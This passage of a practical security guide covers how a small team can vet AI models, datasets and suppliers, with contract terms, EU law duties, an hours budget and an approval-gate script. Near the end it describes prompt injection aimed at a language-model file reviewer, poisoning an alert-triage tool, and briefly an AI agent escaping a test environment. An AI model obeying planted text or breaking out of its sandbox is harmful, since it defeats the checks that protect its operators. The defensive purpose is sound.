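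A change that spoils 2% of replies to similar emails has a 98% chance of spoiling at least one of the 200, and a change that spoils 0.5% has a 63% chance.

The retailer can't choose the version of the receipt assistant. Someone could keep 20 receipts with known totals and upload them after each update, but this is a much weaker test. If the new version misread 5% of receipts, it would still read all 20 correctly about 36% of the time.

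#### Contract terms

A contract can give the team time to run these tests before a change goes live. The periods here are again only starting points.

| Subject | Term to ask for | Weaker wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a change | New weights, lower precision, different built-in instructions or filters, or a new subcontractor | "Major updates", which leaves the decision to the supplier |
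| Notice | An email 30 days ahead. Urgent security fixes can go live at once, with notice within 24 hours | A post on a web page that customers have to check |
| Old versions | At least 90 days' access after the replacement comes out | Retirement "at any time" |
| Failed tests | A right to leave without penalty and recover prepaid fees if the new version fails agreed tests | A promise to "work with" the customer |
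| New AI features | Off until the customer turns them on | A right to add features "from time to time" |
| Incidents | Notice within 72 hours, including for incidents at subcontractors | Notice only "where the law requires" |

The definition of a change matters most, because a long notice period doesn't help if the supplier can decide that a new filter doesn't count as a change. A small customer will often have to accept standard terms, but it can compare suppliers' terms before choosing one, and it has more influence before signing than afterwards. If the terms allow changes without notice, the customer may learn of them only through its own tests.

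### Why suppliers rarely provide an AI bill of materials

An AI bill of materials would answer several of the ten questions, but buyers seldom get one. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a June memo from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, attributes this mainly to the lack of agreed minimum contents. Friedman previously led the US government's work on ordinary software bills of materials.

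CycloneDX and SPDX can already record models and datasets, but according to the memo, there is no agreement on which information a supplier has to include. Suppliers therefore don't know what would satisfy a customer, customers don't know what to request, and toolmakers don't know what to build. If every customer asks for something different, the supplier has to prepare the same facts several times. The G7 list doesn't settle this because it is voluntary, and Friedman and Leiserson find some of its elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended to use consistently.

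Many of the largest commercial model suppliers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so this information is often unavailable for the most widely used models. A supplier may also not know how someone else filtered or edited a dataset before passing it on. The memo recommends recording such gaps as unknown instead of dropping the field.

The memo does not include a survey of suppliers that would show which reason matters most. It does mention more than one major contractor that claims to keep AI bills of materials internally, possibly because they expect government requirements. If those claims are true, some suppliers have more information than they give their customers.

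#### What a buyer can ask for instead

Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting by requiring the supplier to keep an inventory, but not to hand it over. Their sample clause covers software, models, datasets, the sources a model searches, tools and services. The inventory must let the supplier quickly assess whether a new vulnerability or a tampered component affects the customer. The customer can then ask specific questions. For example, a European company worried about privacy could ask for a certificate that the training data met certain rules instead of the full list of sources.

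The payment card industry's security standard sets a precedent by requiring companies to keep an inventory of their custom software and its third-party components. This approach also avoids the trade-secret objection, because the inventory stays with the supplier.

The main weakness is that the customer has to take the supplier's word. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge this and point to contract law, penalties for false claims and outside certification as partial remedies. They also warn that vague promises may not lead suppliers to collect enough data, and that customers would have to ask again each time a threat appears. They therefore see the internal inventory as a step towards requiring a full bill of materials, which a customer can check more easily. If the contract requires a complete list and the product contains an unlisted model, the supplier has clearly broken the contract.

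The memo is aimed at policymakers and doesn't discuss buyers with little bargaining power. The inventory clause may still suit those buyers, because it requires something a well-run supplier already does. A buyer who can't get even that clause can email the supplier the one question about LiteLLM and keep the reply.

Small buyers can also act together. US universities and their partners have shared a free supplier questionnaire, HECVAT, since 2016. EDUCAUSE's *HECVAT 4* (2025) announced new AI questions for it. According to SaltyCloud's *What Is the HECVAT?*, the current version has 321 questions. A supplier has more reason to complete a questionnaire that many customers will accept than one written by a single retailer. Companies in the same trade could agree on a much shorter list of questions.

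### What EU law gives buyers in December 2026

Two EU laws give buyers some help, but most of the duties concerning components don't apply yet.

| Law | Duty or right | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Makers of general-purpose models must document them for companies that build on them | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 89 | Those companies can complain to the European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
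| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers must report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers must agree in writing what the supplier will provide | 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13(5) | Manufacturers must exercise due diligence over third-party components | 11 December 2027 |

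#### The AI Act

A general-purpose model, such as the hosted model that drafts the retailer's replies, is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* (official text as of 27 July 2026) requires the model's maker to give companies that intend to build on it enough information to understand its abilities and limits, and to keep this documentation up to date.

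The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents. They include the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of weights, licence and input limits. They also include the type and origin of its training data and how the maker selected that data. The list doesn't include security test results, past incidents, advance notice of changes or how long the supplier keeps prompts, so the retailer would still have to ask most of the ten questions.

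The duty has other limits. The maker can protect trade secrets, which may leave the account of the training data with little detail. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, but they still have to publish a summary of the training content. The retailer probably qualifies for the documentation on the reply-drafting model because it builds its own system around that model. It probably doesn't qualify for documentation on the model behind the receipt assistant, because the maker of the expenses system built that assistant.

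A company that can't get the documentation may complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened at the end of July. The right to complain took effect on 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 89*. This gives a small buyer some leverage regardless of how much it spends. The buyer should request the documentation in writing, cite Article 53 and keep the reply.

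For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 25* goes further by requiring the system's maker and its suppliers to specify the necessary information, capabilities and technical access in a written agreement. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the purpose is to let makers who rely on other companies' components meet their own duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, added AI models to the supplier products that the article names. The retailer's email application is unlikely to count as high-risk, but a tool that screened its job applicants would. The duties for such tools begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. Until then, a buyer can base its own contract on the article.

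#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, such as software and connected devices, that manufacturers sell in the EU. *Component due diligence*, a guide from the compliance vendor Sorena, describes due diligence under the Act as taking care that a third-party component doesn't compromise the finished product's security. The manufacturer can't pass this responsibility to the component's maker. According to Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, the manufacturer's duty to handle vulnerabilities covers the whole product, including integrated components.

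The dates in the table come from the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A buyer therefore can't yet rely on the due diligence duty in December 2026, but can ask how a manufacturer is preparing for it. A manufacturer that already vets the models in its products should have records to show.

The reporting duty under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes three reports to public authorities: a first notice within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final report. A buyer still needs its own incident clause in the contract, because the duty doesn't cover every incident at every AI supplier.

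It is also not always clear whether a hosted model falls under the Act. Thomas Murray notes that the Commission's July guidance distinguishes cloud processing that is part of a product from outside services that need due diligence. An online-only subscription such as the expenses system may fall outside the Act. If the retailer put its email assistant into a phone app for customers, it could become a manufacturer and have to carry out due diligence on the hosted model. The retailer would then need the supplier's answers for its own compliance records.

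## How should a small team spend its hours?

A small team should spend most of its review time on the few components that could do serious harm and come from unfamiliar publishers, and let an automated gate handle most of the rest. Suppose the retailer's application security team has three engineers looking after 60 applications, which together use 45 downloaded models, 20 datasets and 12 AI suppliers. By the estimates below, checking these components would take the team about 590 hours in the first year and 250 hours in each following year.

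### Sorting components by reach and publisher

A component has wide reach if the answer to any of these is yes:

- Could it, or the company that runs it, expose personal data or passwords?
- Can it act by itself, for example by running commands, sending messages or paying money?
- Does anything important follow from its output before a person or a fixed rule has checked it?

A dataset can affect everything that the model trained on it can affect. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), recommends ranking AI models used in cyber defence by the harm a compromise could cause.

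A publisher counts as established if its own website links to its account on the hub, and it has a record of earlier releases and a working security contact. Download counts don't matter, because attackers' fakes have been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. If a stranger has compressed or fine-tuned a well-known company's model, the stranger counts as the publisher.

| | Established publisher | Little-known publisher |
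|---|---|---|
| **Limited reach** | Light check | Standard check |
| **Wide reach** | Standard check | Full review |

A publisher's good reputation lowers the level of checking by only one step, because even an established publisher can unknowingly train on poisoned web data.

The retailer's sorting model starts in the bottom right corner because it reads customers' emails and nobody knows who is behind example-lab. If the team runs the model in a container with no route to the internet, and a person reviews every request to change bank details, the model's reach becomes limited and it needs only a standard check. By the estimates below, that saves 14 hours of review for about half an hour of work on the container. The team should therefore try to reduce a component's reach before starting a full review.

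| Level | Downloaded model | Dataset | AI supplier | Who approves | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated gate | Source, licence and pinned commit | Account settings and data terms | The gate or the developer. A security engineer checks the developer's answers within a week | Same day |
| Standard | Also read the chat template and any custom code, and run 200 ordinary inputs | Also look for secrets, personal data and duplicates | Also send the unanswered questions from the list of ten | One named security engineer | 3 working days |
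| Full | Also spend a day and a half on behavioural tests | Also look for outliers and read 1,000 items | Also negotiate contract terms and build a test set | A security engineer and the application's owner | 10 working days, or 20 if a supplier has to answer questions |

If the security team misses a time limit for a review, the developer can start work with the component in a test environment that has no real data or passwords. This keeps the project moving without putting an unchecked component into production.

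Each component also needs one named owner, normally the person responsible for the application that uses it. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) considers having organisations assign developers, deployers, managers and end users to every outcome in the Cyber AI Profile. NIST prefers to include these roles but acknowledges that they may add unnecessary complexity. A team of three engineers only needs to record each owner's name in the inventory.

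### The budget

The table assumes that 12 components need a full review, 26 need a standard check and 39 need a light one.

| Work | Setup hours | Hours per component | First-year total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of 60 applications | 16 | 0.5 | 46 | Assumed |
| Gate and internal mirror | 48 | None, but 1 hour a month for patching | 60 | Assumed |
| Pinning, converting and isolating 45 models | 16 | 0.75 | 50 | Share of models with pickle files **measured** (9.3%). Times assumed |
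| Scanner flags from 120 scans | 0 | 0.25 per flag | 2 | Flag rate **measured** (6%). Number of scans and time per flag assumed |
| Full reviews: 6 models, 3 datasets, 3 suppliers | 0 | 16, 16 and 20 | 204 | Assumed |
| Standard checks: 15 models, 7 datasets, 4 suppliers | 0 | 2, 5 and 6 | 89 | Assumed |
| Light checks: 24 models, 10 datasets, 5 suppliers | 0 | 0.25, 2 and 2 | 36 | Assumed |
| 16 new components during the year | 0 | 4 | 64 | Assumed |
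| 24 warnings about malicious components | 0 | 0.5 per warning, plus a reserve of 24 hours for one incident | 36 | Assumed |
| **Total** | **80** | | **587** | |

Only two of the inputs were measured, and neither affects the total much. The pickle share comes from the *DITTO* survey of popular repositories, and the flag rate comes from Ali and Case's test of PickleScan. A team should replace the assumed times with its own after about ten reviews.

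If each engineer has about 1,600 working hours a year, the programme takes 12% of the team's time, or about 11 hours a week. But if the team already spends 40% of its time sorting alerts, which is common in O'Neal's survey, the programme takes a fifth of what remains, so the team has to drop some other work.

In later years, with the setup finished, the team can repeat the full reviews annually in half the time, do half of the standard checks each year, and leave the light checks until something changes. Including new components, warnings and maintenance, the work takes about 250 hours a year.

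Sorting the components saves far more time than any choice of tool. A full review of all 77 would take 1,280 hours, compared with 329 for the mix of reviews in the table.

#### If the scanner raises more or fewer false alarms

The 120 scans cover the existing models, new requests and updated versions. Published false-positive rates for scanners range from about 1% to more than 25%, depending on the tool and the test files.

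| False-positive rate | Flags a year | Total at 15 minutes per flag | Total at 2 hours per flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 585 hours | 587 hours |
| 6% | 7 | 587 hours | 599 hours |
| 25% | 30 | 592 hours | 645 hours |

At 15 minutes per flag, even the worst scanner adds only about seven hours. The two-hour column is for a team that must find the model's original developer or write to the publisher before closing an alert. A clear explanation of each flag helps a team this size more than a lower false-positive rate does.

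These totals hold only if each file raises an alert once. If 60 applications scan their models at every build, one harmless file could raise the same alert hundreds of times. The gate should store each verdict under the file's hash and scan the file again only when the scanner changes.

### The approval gate

The gate is a script that runs when a developer asks for a new model or a new version of one already in use. It can run in the pipeline that already tests code changes.

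1. **Request.** The developer adds a short entry to a shared file, giving the model's repository name and commit, the application, the owner and the answers to the reach questions. The developer also states whether the publisher is established.
2. **Format rule.** The script downloads only permitted types of file to an isolated machine. Pickle files and Python code never arrive. If no weights arrive, or `config.json` contains an `auto_map` entry, the request stops and the developer has to ask for an exception.
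3. **Scan.** The script computes a hash of each file and runs a model scanner. Only a clean result lets the request continue. A failed scan stops it, just as a flag does.
4. **Mirror.** The script copies a model that needs only a light check to the internal mirror at once. Any other model waits for the named engineer. Production servers can load models only from the mirror.
5. **Record.** The script writes the repository name, commit, hashes, licence, application and owner to the inventory, along with the parent model if the publisher names one. It adds the scanner's version and the level of checking.
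6. **Exception.** If a developer needs a model that breaks a rule, an engineer can approve it for up to 90 days. The record gives the reason, the extra limits on the model, the person who accepted the risk and the expiry date.

With Hugging Face's own Python library, the download in the second step takes a few lines. The commit here is invented:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

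snapshot_download(
    "example-lab/mail-sorter",
    revision="4be19c70a3d5e8f1b2c4d6e7f8a9b0c1d2e3f4a5",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "*.txt", "*.jinja"],
    local_dir="/quarantine/mail-sorter",
)
```

Some tokenizers need other file types, so the list will grow a little. A team that uses GGUF models would add `*.gguf` and check each file's length and template. For datasets, the list might contain only Parquet, CSV and JSON files.

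When an exception expires, the mirror should stop serving the model to new builds but leave running applications alone, because a forgotten expiry date could otherwise take down a working service. A reminder two weeks earlier gives the owner time to convert the model, replace it or request a renewal. If someone has renewed an exception three times, the team has in effect changed its rule and should decide whether to keep the change.

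The security team can't inspect a hosted model at the gate, but it can control the API keys. If the team issues a supplier's keys only on request, each application gets its own key, and the supplier's usage report shows how much each application spent.

NIST lists 14 fields that a minimum AI bill of materials might contain. Most are unnecessary for this record, but three are quick to add and useful after an attack: the model's built-in instructions, the document collections it searches, and the hash of the container image it runs in.

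### What to leave undone

The budget works only because the team skips a lot of reasonable checks.

| Work left undone | Hours saved in the first year | Risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Searching model weights for backdoors | Depends on the method, and needs specialist skills | A hidden trigger works until someone notices the damage |
| Behavioural tests on the 39 models without a full review | 468, at 12 each | A model fails on unusual inputs, or follows instructions hidden in a document |
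| Reading 1,000 items from each of the other 17 datasets | 136, at 8 each | Planted examples or poor labels reach training |
| Reading a 320-question questionnaire from every supplier | 192, at 16 each | The team misses a weakness that it never asked about |
| Filling in every field of an AI bill of materials for 65 models and datasets | 130, at an assumed 2 each | A customer's or regulator's question takes days to answer |

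The last four rows total 926 hours, more than the whole programme. Skipping the behavioural tests probably carries the most risk, because ordinary failures are much more common than backdoors. If the team has a spare week, it could test three more models, starting with any whose output goes straight to customers.

Someone outside the security team should sign this list, preferably the executive whose budget would pay for the missing hours. The signature records that the company chose to accept the risk, and it gives the engineers a documented decision to revisit when an application's reach changes.

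### The order that official guidance suggests

Official guidance agrees on most of the measures but gives a small team little help with their order.

Megas and colleagues come closest. Their draft rates each outcome 1, 2 or 3, and organisations should normally deal with the outcomes rated 1 immediately, as far as their resources allow. These are some of the ratings for securing an organisation's own AI systems:

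| Rating | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | Make supply-chain risk part of general risk management. Monitor each supplier's risks throughout the relationship. Keep an inventory of data and its origins. Map network traffic |
| 2 | Rank suppliers by importance. Put security terms in contracts. Vet suppliers before signing. Keep inventories of software and outside services |
| 3 | Agree on security roles with suppliers, partly through an AI bill of materials |

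Tracking network connections to model hubs and dataset sources suits a small team especially well because the team can start with the logs it already keeps. Megas and colleagues see value in this tracking because the connections can reveal an attempted supply-chain attack. According to the draft, standard cybersecurity practices apply to seven of the ten supply-chain outcomes, which supports extending existing processes instead of building new ones.

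NIST may remove the ratings. After more than 1,400 comments on the draft, its *Discussion Essay* (2026) for an April working session listed removal as the preferred option. NIST argues that priorities differ between sectors, could clash with those in its other profiles and would soon go out of date. It also worries that a low rating could make it harder for an organisation to justify spending on something critical to it. These are good reasons for a document with such a broad audience, but removing the ratings would leave a team of three without the ranking it most needs. NIST was still reviewing comments in mid-November 2026, according to *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page.

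The US defence guidance leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI ML Supply Chain Risks and Mitigations* on 13 March 2026, and agencies from seven other countries support the same advice. The guidance recommends quarantining outside data, using file formats that can't run code, keeping a register of approved models, and requiring an AI bill of materials. It also gives some hints about how practical some measures are. It describes choosing trusted sources as simple but effective, and safer file formats as having few significant downsides, but warns that training several models to compare their results may be impractical for lower-risk uses.

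OWASP ranks the supply chain third among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. Megas and colleagues cite that entry for all ten of their supply-chain outcomes. But a team can't use a ranking of risks as its order of work, because a serious risk may take months to reduce and a smaller one only an afternoon.

None of this guidance is designed for a small team. Megas and colleagues assume that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme, and the defence guidance is mainly for large organisations and governments. Neither source estimates how many hours its advice would take to follow.

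#### Patching first or listing first

The vendor plan in *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) puts the work in a different order. It starts with patching AI packages and replacing exposed keys in the first 30 days, then moves to an inventory of AI agents, and leaves a complete AI inventory until after day 90. The report describes data from more than 1,200 organisations that use the cloud security company Orca.

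Data from Orca, which sells a product for finding these problems, gives some support for acting quickly. Among organisations that run AI packages, 81% have at least one with a known vulnerability. Half of the vulnerability alerts now concern a flaw with a public exploit, compared with 0.2% in Orca's 2024 report. Of organisations that use AI, 29.5% keep at least one AI key in an insecure place. Orca also reports that 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remain unpatched, but this figure is harder to interpret. If an alert disappears once someone installs the fix, nearly all the remaining alerts will be unpatched however quickly people work.

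The two orders conflict less than they seem to. Patching packages and responding to a malicious model both require a list of what the team uses. An SCA tool already provides the list of packages, but most teams have yet to list their models. A team without SCA has to start by making a list, whichever order it follows. A team with SCA can patch in the first week and start the model inventory in the second.

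At 11 hours a week, the retailer's team could proceed like this:

- **Week 1:** Turn off custom code, upgrade AI packages that have public exploits and replace any exposed keys.
- **Weeks 2 to 5:** Make the inventory and sort the components.
- **Weeks 6 to 11:** Build the gate, the mirror and a standard isolated container.
- **Weeks 12 to 29:** Carry out the 12 full reviews.
- **The rest of the year:** Work through the standard and light checks.

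Nearly three months pass before the first full review, so the team should start by building the container, then move the six riskiest models into it right away. Moving all six takes about three hours.

### Central approval or developer freedom

One reason to approve models centrally is that developers seldom check a model's hash or origin, judging by the public code that Nguyen and colleagues studied. A single approval step can run that check every time and create the inventory record as well.

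The main argument against requiring approval is that it causes delays. A developer may try ten models before choosing one, and a security team of three can't review all ten. If approval takes two weeks, someone will copy a model from a personal laptop, and the company will have a model that nobody has checked or listed. Developers also know more than the security team about which model suits the job.

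The best compromise is probably to control what reaches production and leave experiments alone. Developers can download whatever they like to a shared test machine that has no customer data, passwords or access to internal systems. Only the model they choose for production goes through the security check. The test machine can't be a developer's laptop, because laptops usually hold keys to the company's code and cloud accounts. Several of the 2026 attacks tried to steal such keys.

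No study seems to compare these arrangements, so the team should measure its own. It can record how long requests wait and how many models in production don't appear in the mirror's records. If the second number rises, the gate is too slow or too strict.

### Bought platforms or free tools

A commercial platform might take over the inventory, the gate, the mirror and the scanning, which account for 108 of the 587 hours in the first year and about 29 hours a year after that. People still have to read datasets, question suppliers and judge test results.

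At an assumed cost of $100 an hour, the platform would save at most $10,800 of staff time in the first year and $2,900 in each later year. A small team therefore shouldn't pay much more than that for these functions alone. The calculation changes if the company's SCA supplier includes them at no extra charge, if nobody on the team can maintain a script, or if the company scans thousands of models.

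Free tools also create work that is easy to overlook. If the engineer who wrote the gate leaves, the other two have to learn how it works, and they have no supplier to call when it breaks. Both free and commercial tools can themselves be exploited. In 2026, attackers got into LiteLLM through a free scanner, according to LiteLLM, and an AI agent broke out of OpenAI's test environment through a commercial package store.

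A small team can reasonably start with free tools and keep its inventory in a standard format such as CycloneDX, so that it can move to a platform later without starting again.

### Using AI models to triage alerts

Vendors are quickly adding AI to application security tools, but there is more evidence about which AI features customers use than about how accurate those features are. Forrester's *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous* describes a survey of 31 vendors, who reported the most customer adoption for analysing data, summarising information, and recommending rules and responses. Trust is the main barrier, ahead of technical ability. The vendors were describing their own customers, and the survey didn't test whether the summaries or recommendations were right.

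The closest accuracy figures come from research on narrower tasks. DITTO uses a language model to judge pickle files. Its default model missed none of 92 malicious files, but GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 in the same role. The models that Zhang and colleagues tried as dataset reviewers often disagreed with people. Stronger models may do better, but a team has to test the exact model it will use.

Even with a perfect score on 92 files, the language model reviewer's true miss rate could be as high as 3.2% at 95% confidence. Attackers will also design new files to fool it. A malicious file can include text addressed to the model, such as a false comment that the security team has already approved the code.

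If a triage tool learns from past decisions, an attacker can teach it to ignore an alarm. Megas and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly sets off an alarm without disrupting the network, until the system learns to treat the behaviour as harmless and stops alerting anyone. Someone could likewise publish dozens of harmless models that all trigger one scanner rule, then publish a malicious model that triggers it too. The team should choose a tool that lets it turn off automatic learning or review what the tool has learned.

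AI triage of model scans would save the retailer almost no time, since those flags take only about two hours a year. It could save much more on ordinary alerts. If the three engineers spend 40% of their time on triage, or 1,920 hours a year, cutting that by a fifth would free 384 hours, nearly two-thirds of the first-year budget. The one-fifth reduction is an assumption, so the team should run a trial before relying on it.

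For the trial, the team can take 200 alerts that people have already settled, including every real problem it can find, and run them through the tool. Megas and colleagues suggest three measures: precision, recall and how often people overrule the tool. Recall matters most, because a missed attack does far more harm than a few extra minutes of reading. The trial should also cover pricing. Forrester found that many vendors include AI features in their existing price, while others charge by use for advanced ones such as automated fixes, so a month with many alerts could be expensive.

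If the results are good, the tool can start by summarising and ranking alerts while people still close them. The team might later let it close one common type of alert by itself, after an engineer has reread 300 alerts of that type that the tool would have dismissed. If none was a real problem, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such dismissals are wrong. This review takes 25 hours at five minutes per alert, and the team would have to repeat it whenever the vendor changes the underlying model.
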